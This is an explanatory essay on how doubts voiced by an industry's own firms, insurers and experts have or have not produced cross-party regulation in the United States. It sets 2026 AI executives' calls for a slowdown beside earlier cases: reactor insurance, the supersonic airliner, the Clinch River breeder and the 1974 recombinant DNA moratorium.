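# When an industry distrusts its own technology: business doubt and cross-party agreement on regulation

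## What it means for an industry to distrust a technology, and why both parties might listen

Industry skepticism is distrust of a technology by people with a professional or financial stake in it: the firms that make it, the businesses that use it, the insurers and investors who carry its risks, and the scientists and engineers who know how it works. Politicians from opposing parties have sometimes agreed to restrict a technology after these people voiced doubts, and have sometimes ignored them. Whether both parties respond matters in the United States because Senate rules have long let a large minority block most bills, so a lasting federal restriction generally needs votes from both Republicans and Democrats.

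In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for their own industry to slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). All three companies are frontier developers. They build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. President Donald Trump replied in a post asking when anyone had seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

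Trump meant this rhetorically, and in the same post he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Taken literally, it is a good question with two rival answers. The leaders may believe the danger is real, in which case a request that could ruin them deserves some weight, or the rules may not ruin them. Timothy Carney, a columnist at the Washington Examiner, leaned toward the second answer on the day of Trump's post. In *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, Carney (2026) mocked the assumption that big business always wants to be left alone. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in a February 2025 speech in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

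### Distrust by an industry and distrust of an industry

An underwriter who refuses to insure a reactor because he doubts its safety is an industry skeptic, while a voter who thinks the reactor's owner is greedy may have no opinion about the reactor itself. Either attitude can bring the parties together. Fortune (2026) reported in May that much of Trump's MAGA movement favored regulating AI, even as technology billionaires lobbied him to drop an executive order on the subject. A populist Republican and a progressive Democrat could vote for the same limits on AI companies because both resent the companies' power, even if no engineer had warned of danger. It would then be wrong to attribute their agreement to doubts within the industry.

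People who distrust AI companies may discount the companies' warnings about their technology as well as their reassurances. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for its own benefit. 404 Media noted that many of the industry's loudest critics would agree, because warnings about powerful AI make the companies that build it look powerful and valuable. Growing hostility to AI companies could therefore make a restriction easier to pass while making the companies' own warnings less persuasive.

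Cross-party agreement, meaning that members of opposed parties back the same measure, varies in strength. It is weakest when politicians on both sides say they are worried, which is easy and commits them to nothing. It is stronger when they jointly sponsor a bill, and strongest when a law passes with votes from both sides.

### Who the doubters are

Makers usually know the most about a technology and have the most to lose from limits on it, but they seldom all agree. In September 2026, some AI executives were calling for caution while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A large maker can also benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. So whether a maker's warning is a statement against interest,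 meaning a claim that would hurt the speaker if others acted on it, depends on the proposed rule.

Business users and funders of AI bear risks created by other companies' products. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) describes a council launched in November 2026 by seven large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, General Motors and Pfizer. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, complained that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the businesses that run on their models. He also worried about what happens if a safety problem leads to the abrupt shutdown of a model that firms have built into critical systems. These companies remain optimistic about AI but have doubts about the terms on which they depend on it, and the fear of a sudden shutdown is partly a doubt about regulation. Insurers and investors can go further and act on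 their doubts. An insurer that declines to write a policy gives up the premium, which is evidence that its doubts are sincere.

A threatened trade is an established business that a new technology could displace, so it stands to gain if the technology fails. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, described butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine and railroads that wanted limits on trucks. By the early 1930s, he wrote, every state regulated the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, since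 trucks of that era competed poorly over long distances. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

The railroads' motive is clear, but it is less certain that it explains the rules. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a review of Stigler's article and its influence, Carrigan and Coglianese relay the objection that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads. Legislatures that cared only about safety might have set much the same rules, so a threatened industry's position can be both self-serving and correct.

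Technical experts include academic scientists and company engineers. If they warn about a technology, they may risk their jobs, research money or the value of their shares, though a warning can also bring them prestige and funding. Stanciuc reported that 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development.

### Four ways the doubt could move both parties

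The most familiar argument is that a warning is believable when giving it harms the speaker's own interests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that harm can matter. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, and a firm that would profit from regulation warns that it is. The firm would give this warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not, because it wants the rule in either case. The probability that the danger is real and the firm warns of it is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the probability that the danger is not real and the firm warns anyway is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. After the warning, the listener's estimate is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45), or about 15%, which is only slightly higher than before.

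Now suppose the warning comes from a firm that would lose from regulation. This firm is more reluctant to speak up, so it warns with a probability of only 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. The same arithmetic gives 0.05 for a true warning and 0.045 for a false alarm, so the estimated probability that the danger is real is about 53%.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
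|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that would profit from rules | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15% | 4% |
| Firm that would lose from rules | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 6% |
| Firm that would say the same either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

A warning's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the firm is to give it if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe. That ratio is 1.6 for the firm that would profit from rules and 10 for the firm that would lose. If a listener thinks the speaker would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener has no reason to update. Silence from a firm that would gain from rules is slightly better evidence of safety than silence from a firm with something to hide.

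Business doubt could also help a regulatory bill pass without persuading anyone, by removing the usual opposition. Ordinary voters have little reason to study a regulatory proposal, but the affected firms have a strong one. Carrigan and Coglianese list what these firms can offer politicians in return for help: campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party members, and help with turning out voters. If the firms ask for a rule, or just don't lobby against it, the bill loses its best-organized opponents. But if the industry is divided, a few large companies that keep lobbying may be enough to stop a bill that their competitors support.

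An industry's doubts can also give legislators political cover. A legislator who has campaigned against red tape takes less of a risk in voting for a new rule if the regulated companies have asked for it, because the vote no longer looks hostile to business. The legislator's beliefs about the technology need not change. But a party's leader can take this cover away. After Trump called the fears a hoax, Vance and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him, Stan reported. That left Republicans who wanted to cite the AI executives with less cover.

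Lastly, business doubt can ally people who want regulation for commercial reasons with people who want it for moral ones. The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he had gone to work for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell liquor when the stores are shut.

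Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued more strongly that lasting social regulation needs both groups, since neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that the commercial partner cares more about the details of a rule than its principle. For example, the Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulfur eastern coal, which would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal.

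To win agreement between parties, the moral half of such a coalition needs an argument that both accept. But Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on experience in several administrations, found that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically with who is in power.

Yandle's mechanism is hard to reconcile with the argument from cost. A bootlegger profits from the rule and need not doubt the product, so its testimony is about as credible as that of the first firm in the table. A company cannot easily be both a credible witness against its own interest and a member of the coalition that gains from the rule. But where some makers lose from a rule and others gain, a politician may get credible evidence from the first group and money from the second. In any particular case, it is useful to know which of the two a company was supplying.

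### Why the doubt might not persuade

Stigler would have answered Trump's question by saying that industries call for regulation all the time. In his 1971 article, he proposed that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things that firms want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because new entrants would come in and share it, whereas control over entry helps keep them out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

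Stigler's article has become the standard citation for regulatory capture, the idea that firms can get rules meant to restrain them shaped to serve them instead, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the article never used the phrase. A firm can profit even from a rule that restricts it. Yandle's 1999 essay cites the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which in the early 1990s had to limit logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl. The same protections closed more than five million acres of federal timberland, lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% in a year.

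Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese note that within a decade or so of the article the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if regulation exists to protect existing firms, and that industries fought many of the environmental rules of the period and lost. They also observe that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interest without showing one. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a softer version. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes it, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large, established firms. For example, drug makers must prove that their products work, and big companies can afford this far more easily than small ones. This seems the right way to read a frontier developer's request for regulation. Evidence that the company would gain is a reason to give its word less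 weight, but it is little help in judging whether the danger exists.

The audience can be another obstacle. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people form political opinions largely from what politicians and commentators tell them, and resist messages they recognize as coming from the other side. A party cue is a signal that shows a party's supporters which side of an issue is theirs, and the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to notice it. Attentive supporters of both parties move together when their leaders agree and diverge more than other supporters when their leaders disagree. In Zaller's main example, the Vietnam War, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support the war early on. After leaders divided, attentive liberals turned against it and attentive conservatives largely did not.

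Zaller's finding fits with the Bayesian example because a party cue can change what listeners believe about the speaker. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both put the danger at 10% and hear the same warning from the same company. The Democrat thinks the company is speaking against its own interest and raises their estimate to 53%. The Republican has heard from party leaders that the warning is a ploy, concludes that the company would have issued it regardless, and stays at 10%. They are now 43 points apart, though each has reasoned correctly from what they believe about the company. It would take experiments on persuasion to show how far real voters behave this way, but the example suggests that a warning has a better chance with both parties if it arrives before their leaders have taken sides.

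### What to ask of each case

When a technology has come up for restriction, these explanations are easier to separate if we know who doubted it, what the doubters stood to gain or lose, whether they spoke before the parties agreed, and what binding rule followed.

Checking the timing helps avoid the common mistake of crediting a company's change of heart for an agreement that came first. Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases, in June 1998, six months after governments had concluded the protocol. Its change of heart therefore cannot have helped to bring the protocol about. The change was also not plainly against Shell's interest. Yandle's essay quotes the chairman of Shell's British parent company on promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and natural gas stood to gain from limits on carbon.

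Counting only requests for binding rules excludes much of what politicians and companies announce together. For instance, Rugaber and colleagues reported that the accord Trump and AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 was voluntary. A binding rule can also leave an industry freer than before. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, so a company that faces strict laws in several states may have good reason to ask Congress for a mild one.

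## Reactor insurance, the supersonic airliner and the breeder reactor, 1957 to 1983

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the US government backed several expensive technologies whose private partners would risk only a limited amount of their own money. Congress responded to this reluctance inconsistently. In 1957 it made up for insurers' caution about nuclear reactors by pledging public money. But it stopped paying for a supersonic airliner in 1971 and for an experimental reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983. Members of both parties voted for each cancellation, against the wishes of a Republican president.

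### Insurers and the first commercial reactors

Insurers set premiums largely from records of past losses, and in the mid-1950s commercial reactors had no such record. A bad accident might also cost far more than a fire at an ordinary factory. Many insurers refused to cover nuclear plants, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Price-Anderson Nuclear Indemnity Act*, and a company that built one without insurance could lose everything in a single accident.

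Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, named after Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois, both Democrats. The House passed it on 1 July 1957 and the Senate on 16 August, with little controversy or discussion, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, signed it in September.

Under the Act, a reactor owner had to buy as much liability insurance as private companies would sell, and the government promised up to $500 million on top. A White House memo in the Ford Library gives the limit on total liability as $560 million, so private insurers initially carried $60 million, or about 11%. By the mid-1970s, when the memo was written, they were willing to carry $125 million, which reduced the government's share to $435 million of the same total.

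Nobody was liable for damage above the limit. If an accident in 1957 had caused a hypothetical $2 billion of harm, insurers would have paid $60 million and the government $500 million, and the victims would have absorbed the other $1.44 billion unless Congress voted them more. The public therefore took on risk both as taxpayers and as potential victims. Critics called the arrangement an indirect subsidy, and its defenders did not really dispute that it helped the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with encouraging private investment, and American Nuclear Insurers, which represents the companies that sell the coverage, describes the Act's purpose in much the same way. Some public interest groups later supported the Act because, without it, a bankrupt utility's victims could have claimed only on the private policy.

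The insurers' caution was presumably sincere, since it cost them premiums, but the reason for it is less clear. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion, the average annual loss would be only $1,000, but an insurer with $100 million still could not write the policy, because it could not pay the claim. An insurer could therefore consider reactors very safe and still refuse to cover them fully. The $60 million limit is evidence of how much the insurers could afford to lose, but only weak evidence that they expected accidents.

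Whatever the insurers believed, their reluctance influenced Congress, which wrote the Act to cover the risk they would not insure. But the result was help for the industry. If Congress had done nothing, the lack of insurance might have slowed the construction of private reactors without any new rule. Congress could easily remove that obstacle because a promise to pay after an accident required no money in the 1957 budget.

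The insurers' doubts have outlasted the original arrangement. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that all property and liability policies in the United States still exclude nuclear accidents. Some insurers have recently begun to exclude AI in much the same way. Reactor owners now buy $500 million of separate private liability coverage for each site. They insure one another for losses above that amount, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total coverage available at more than $16 billion.

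### The supersonic transport

A supersonic transport, or SST, is an airliner that flies faster than sound. By 1963 Britain and France were developing the Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had taken options on six. That June, President John Kennedy committed the US government to paying for a faster American version. Primack and von Hippel describe what followed in *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of their book *Advice and Dissent* (1974).

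The supersonic transport (SST) faced commercial doubts from the beginning. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program." Even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the plane would compete with large subsonic jets.

The airlines are harder to classify. They ordered 122 of the American planes, according to HistoryLink, and some had money in the project. But neither they nor the manufacturers offered to take over the development bill, which the government expected to recover from royalties on future sales. In March 1971, Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who said he had studied the contract, warned the House that the public would get its money back only if the plane met specific criteria, including titanium construction and a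 cruising speed of at least 2.2 times the speed of sound (Congressional Record, 1971). So the airlines had shown interest in buying a finished plane, but taxpayers carried most of the risk that the project would not produce one worth buying.

That risk grew as the design changed. Boeing won the competition in 1967 with a design whose wings would swing back for fast flight and forward for landing, but the machinery to move them proved too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the program, then chose a bigger and louder plane over a less economical one or cancellation. The design weight rose from a target of 350,000 pounds to 750,000.

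A heavier plane makes a stronger sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. The boom follows the plane throughout its supersonic flight, along a strip tens of miles wide. Kennedy's proposal had limited the extra air pressure from the boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot during cruising and 2 during acceleration, and had compared 2.5 to close-range thunder. The new design would produce about 2 during cruising and 3.5 during acceleration.

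The noise was also a commercial problem. If the plane could not fly supersonically over land, airlines would want it mainly for ocean routes. Boeing would sell fewer planes and have to recover more of the development cost on each, and the government would collect less in royalties. The FAA based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land, although its own test had given it reason to doubt that the public would accept them. In 1964 it had subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot, which was weaker than the booms either version of the plane would make. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had filed claims for damage such as broken glass.

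### What the experts told Nixon, and what Congress heard

President Richard Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials reported "a large element of doubt" about whether the SST could compete with subsonic jets, and its environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the booms intolerable. The other review, by outside technical experts, became known as the Garwin Report after the physicist Richard Garwin. It recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead with the SST that September, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

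The reversal by Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, is a reason for caution about trusting experts who serve the people they advise. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidize a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance." A year later he supported the supersonic airliner and explained to a congressman, "I am a soldier." The earlier statement is more informative, because by the time of the second he would probably have had to resign to say anything else.

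The administration kept the Garwin Report secret until long after the fight was over, but Garwin could still testify, and did when congressional committees asked. He told them that one SST at 125 decibels would be as noisy at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together, if each jet met the 108-decibel limit for subsonic planes. Every 10 decibels multiplies sound power by ten, so a 17-decibel gap is a factor of 10 to the power of 1.7, or about 50.

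The economic case against the plane came partly from people with no interest in aviation. Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had turned against the SST while working at the Department of Transportation, organized the Coalition Against the SST in 1970. It brought together conservation groups and the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which the physicist William Shurcliff ran from home in the evenings. With help from Senate aides, the coalition persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from the free-market advocate Milton Friedman to the leading liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project. When the Department of Transportation sent congressional offices maps of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew a rival map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

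The experts were not unanimous. Thirty-four scientists and engineers signed a statement in favor of the SST in December 1970, alongside DuBridge's successor, Edward David. Senator Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, accused the prominent scientists who opposed it of lending their names to "far-fetched and hypothetical possibilities."

### Why the SST votes changed

In December 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 against striking the SST money from a spending bill, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. By then Representative Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin Democrat, had obtained the release of the government committee's damning papers, yet Congress voted much as it had in 1966 and 1967. Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, both Democrats from Boeing's home state of Washington, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars and could reward or punish colleagues.

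Support then fell quickly. The House approved the money by only 176 to 172 in the spring of 1970, and in December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to strike it. On 18 March 1971 the House also voted to strike it, by 215 to 204. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it.

Seventeen of those 51 senators were Republicans, more than a third of the party's senators, and nearly all the other 34 were Democrats. If three of the Republicans had switched sides, the plane would have survived the vote. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that Nixon lost almost half of the Republicans in the House. He had telephoned John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, one of two wavering Republican senators, to plead for a yes vote, but both senators voted no.

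Expert doubt alone probably does not explain this, because much of the same evidence had been available in 1969 and had changed almost nothing. The difference in 1970 was that newspapers covered the issue and environmentalists raised it in that year's Senate races. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes and pressuring colleagues does not work once an issue has "the full focus of national attention on it." Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities for the money, and that expert testimony on the plane's poor economics settled the matter.

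The testimony seems to have mattered, though perhaps more for some members than for others. A liberal Democrat could oppose the supersonic airliner for its noise and pollution, while a conservative who disliked environmentalists could cite Milton Friedman against it. But the doubt came from economists and scientists, and the companies themselves were pushing for the plane. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Senate voted no despite pressure from the administration, labor and industry.

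After the Senate vote, William Magruder, the government's director of the program, said he saw no sign of the private sector stepping in. The Press' *S.S.T. Project Likely to Die After Senate Vote* (1971) reported that a group of California and New York banks was still considering a loan, but Magruder seemed to doubt that they would make it. Investors' reluctance fits the opponents' case, but it came too late to have influenced the vote.

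### The breeder reactor at Clinch River

An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy by splitting uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. In a breeder reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons from the core and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which can be used as fuel. If the reactor makes more than one new fuel atom for each one it consumes, it ends up with more fuel than it started with.

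The breeder reactor looked valuable around 1970, when planners expected a boom in nuclear power to use up the cheap uranium. Congress authorized a demonstration plant at Clinch River, which the government and the electric utilities would fund together. But demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, and uranium stayed plentiful. Eliot Marshall reported in *Perils of Clinch River* (Science, 1982) that, by recent estimates, breeders would pay off only if uranium cost between $120 and $280 a pound, while the Department of Energy expected a price of $48 in 1995. The Congressional Research Service concluded in a review that breeders were unlikely to be economic before 2020.

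Environmentalists had a different objection. They feared that commercial breeders would make plutonium, which can be used in bombs, an everyday commodity. President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, shared some of this worry about a "plutonium economy," and called the project "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" in a statement collected by the American Presidency Project. Ronald Reagan, his Republican successor, supported the project.

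The utilities had promised $257 million at the start, and this sum stayed fixed as the estimated cost rose. The table uses estimates that senators cited in the Congressional Record (1983). It also includes a higher estimate from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, reported in its *1982 Scorecard Vote*.

| Estimate | Total cost | Utilities' $257 million as a share |
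|---|---|---|
| First estimate, about 1970 | $400 million | 64% |
| Revised estimate, early 1970s | $700 million | 37% |
| August 1974 | $1.7 billion | 15% |
| April 1977 | $2.2 billion | 12% |
| December 1980 | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Department of Energy, 1983, with startup costs | $4.1 billion | 6% |
| GAO, 1982, with five years of operation | $8.8 billion | 3% |

The 3% figure that opponents liked to quote was based on a GAO total that included billions of dollars in interest on government borrowing. The other estimates left that interest out, so the fairest comparison is probably between 64% and 6%. The original law limited the federal share of the capital cost to half. Congress removed that limit in 1975, and taxpayers covered each increase after that.

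### Asking the industry to pay more

In late 1982 the House voted to end the funding, but the Senate voted to continue the project by a margin of one. Congress then told the Department of Energy to look for ways to bring in more private money. This was a sensible test of the utilities and manufacturers, who said that breeders had a great commercial future. If they believed it, they had a reason to buy a larger share of the first one.

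The Department of Energy delivered its plan in August 1983. The GAO told Congress that about $1.66 billion had already gone into the project and that finishing it would take another $2.5 billion. Private sources would supply $1 billion of this, but the terms did not show strong confidence in the project. The utilities already owed $175 million of it on their original pledge, with interest. Another $675 million was a loan, which the project would repay by selling about $1 billion in bonds with a federal guarantee. The remaining $150 million would come from investors who would own part of the plant, and the plan protected their tax benefits against future changes in the law.

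The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, calculated that those owners would earn about 37% a year after tax. It also found that the plan would cost the government almost $250 million more than paying the whole bill itself. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican who led the opposition, said that the utilities had not raised their contribution at all.

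The industry had failed the test, but this does not prove that it thought breeders were a bad technology. A demonstration plant produces knowledge that every utility can use, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. The benefits were also decades away, and the government had already changed its mind about the project more than once. The plan does show that private investors would not take a serious risk on Clinch River at that price and on that schedule. That was damaging because a demonstration plant is meant to prepare a technology for the market.

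Publicly, most of the industry still wanted the Clinch River breeder reactor. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in *That Clinches It* that Westinghouse and the private utilities lobbied hard for it. A few insiders disagreed. Mason Willrich, a vice president of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, had argued in 1981 that there would be no market for breeders without a long expansion of ordinary reactors, and that cleaning up after the accident at Three Mile Island should come first. Arnold Kramish, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought that continuing the project might be the best way to kill the American nuclear program. Both men wanted nuclear power to succeed, so their criticism was hard for the project's supporters to dismiss.

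### Taxpayer groups and environmentalists

The alliance against Clinch River included the conservative Heritage Foundation, the National Taxpayers Union, the Council for a Competitive Economy, Nader's group Public Citizen and several environmental organizations. These groups could oppose the project together without agreeing about nuclear power. Environmentalists hoped the breeder had no future. The Heritage Foundation accepted that it might well be the technology of the future, but objected to the government picking an energy "winner" and bribing private companies to invest in it.

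Their allies in Congress divided the argument along similar lines. Humphrey addressed fellow conservatives and read them a Heritage memo and editorials from the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Times. He stressed that the broader breeder research program, which he supported, would continue. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, warned that terrorists could get hold of plutonium. Claudine Schneider, a Rhode Island Republican, led the campaign in the House.

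This coalition differed somewhat from the bootleggers and Baptists that Yandle described, because none of these groups had an obvious product to sell if the reactor was cancelled. Some conservatives may also have had a less noble motive. Marshall reported a story that they wanted to punish Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, for pushing through a tax increase, and Clinch River was in Baker's home state. Henry Sokolski, a member of Humphrey's staff, did not deny the quarrel but said that the waste mattered more.

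On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to reject the new money, which ended the project. Thirty-three Democrats and 23 Republicans voted to end it, and 10 Democrats and 30 Republicans voted to save it. Republicans held the majority, and nearly half of them voted against both their president and their Senate leader, in whose state the project was located.

There is better evidence here that business reluctance influenced votes. Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, had long supported nuclear power and chaired the subcommittee that oversaw its regulation. He told the Senate that those who stood to benefit from a project should "put up or shut up," that the financing plan did not meet Congress's demand for more private money, and that he would therefore "most reluctantly" oppose it.

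But the reluctance cannot explain most of the opposition. The Senate had protected the project by 64 to 33 in 1979 and by only 48 to 46 in 1981, well before anyone drew up the plan. In September 1982 it fell one vote short of cutting off the money. The number of senators voting to end the project rose from 48 in 1982 to 56 a year later, which turned their narrow defeat into a comfortable win. The failed test can account for at most those eight extra votes, and some of them may have come from elections, worry about the deficit, or the recent default on $2.25 billion of bonds for nuclear plants in Washington State.

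### Ending a subsidy and imposing a rule

Neither cancellation restricted private companies. Boeing could still have built an SST with its own money, and the utilities could still have built a breeder if they had obtained a license. Refusing to pay for a technology is much easier than restricting it, partly because of how Congress works. A project that depends on regular appropriations needs the approval of both chambers each time, so its opponents have to win in only one. In May 1971 the House reversed itself and voted 201 to 195 to revive the SST, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST II* (1971). The Senate voted 58 to 37 against it a week later, which ended the revival.

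Presidents also have less power to rescue a project than to block a rule. Nixon wanted to continue the airliner and Reagan the breeder reactor, but a president cannot use a veto to obtain money that Congress has declined to provide. A law that restricts private companies has to pass both chambers, and if the president vetoes it, supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

Cutting a subsidy is also easier for conservatives to support than a ban. Someone who believes that markets should choose technologies can vote against a federal breeder reactor on principle, and would probably vote against banning a private one on the same principle. The losers are also easier to compensate when the dispute is about public money. After refusing to revive the SST, the Senate voted 92 to 3 to pay the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it, according to The Press' *S.S.T.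 Vote* (1971).

The SST fight did lead to one binding restriction. In 1972 the FAA prohibited commercial jets from making sonic booms over land, and Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff the most credit for this. But an agency made the rule, and by then there was no American supersonic airliner for it to harm.

Congress was less willing to act against a plane that already existed. In 1976 Senator Lowell Weicker, a Connecticut Republican, proposed to keep civil supersonic aircraft out of American airports by denying federal money for accommodating them. The Concorde was about five times as noisy as the largest subsonic planes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Concorde (SST) Landing* (1976), and US environmental agencies opposed letting it land. The Senate rejected the proposal by 50 votes to 31. The comparison with 1971 is imperfect because a ban would have offended Britain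 and France and would not have saved the federal government much money.

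## Scientists and companies ask for limits on genetic engineering, 1974 to the present

Boeing and most of the nuclear industry wanted their projects to go ahead, but scientists and companies in genetic engineering have repeatedly asked for limits on it: biologists in 1974, the agricultural company Monsanto in 1986, and gene-therapy companies since 2015. Congress wrote a binding restriction only for editing human embryos, a service the gene-therapy companies had little interest in selling.

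### The moratorium of 1974

The Embryo Project Encyclopedia defines recombinant DNA as DNA that scientists make by combining genetic material from two sources. Scientists can put this DNA into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides.

By 1974 some of the biologists developing this method feared they might create a dangerous germ by accident. In April, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their open letter, published in the journal Science that July, called for a moratorium on the experiments that seemed most dangerous until an international conference could assess the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* lists those involving animal tumor viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National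 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Berg's group appealed to their own colleagues, whereas the AI employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 asked it for tools to slow development. The appeal required a sacrifice from the people who made it, because scientists compete to publish first and businesses were becoming interested too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how a single experiment increased the fear that harmful genes would escape from laboratories and encouraged entrepreneurs.

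In February 1975, more than 130 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters attended the conference at Asilomar, a retreat on the California coast. The scientists agreed on principles for restarting the work, under which laboratories should contain an experiment more securely the more dangerous it might be. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued rules that included many of these principles, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. A university that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. A company spending its own money had no legal duty to follow them, though companies generally said they would.

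### Why Congress did not legislate

On the day the NIH rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council imposed a temporary moratorium and lifted it early in 1977. Several other local governments passed their own ordinances.

Members of Congress had introduced two bills by March 1977 and introduced fourteen more over the next few years. Many people thought some law was inevitable. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a national commission with authority over all recombinant DNA research, including research by companies.

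Many of the scientists who had accepted the NIH rules lobbied against Kennedy's bill. They expected the commission it proposed to be slow to relax its rules if the danger proved small, and evidence was growing that the danger was small. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened bacteria used in most laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill that autumn, citing new evidence about the risks. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. None of the bills became law.

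Self-restraint therefore replaced federal legislation, though not local laws. The NIH rules let opponents of the bills argue that a working system already existed. But those rules did not bind companies, and they would have been much harder to defend if the evidence in 1977 had been more alarming. Because Congress never held a final vote, we can't tell whether Democrats and Republicans would have agreed on a statute.

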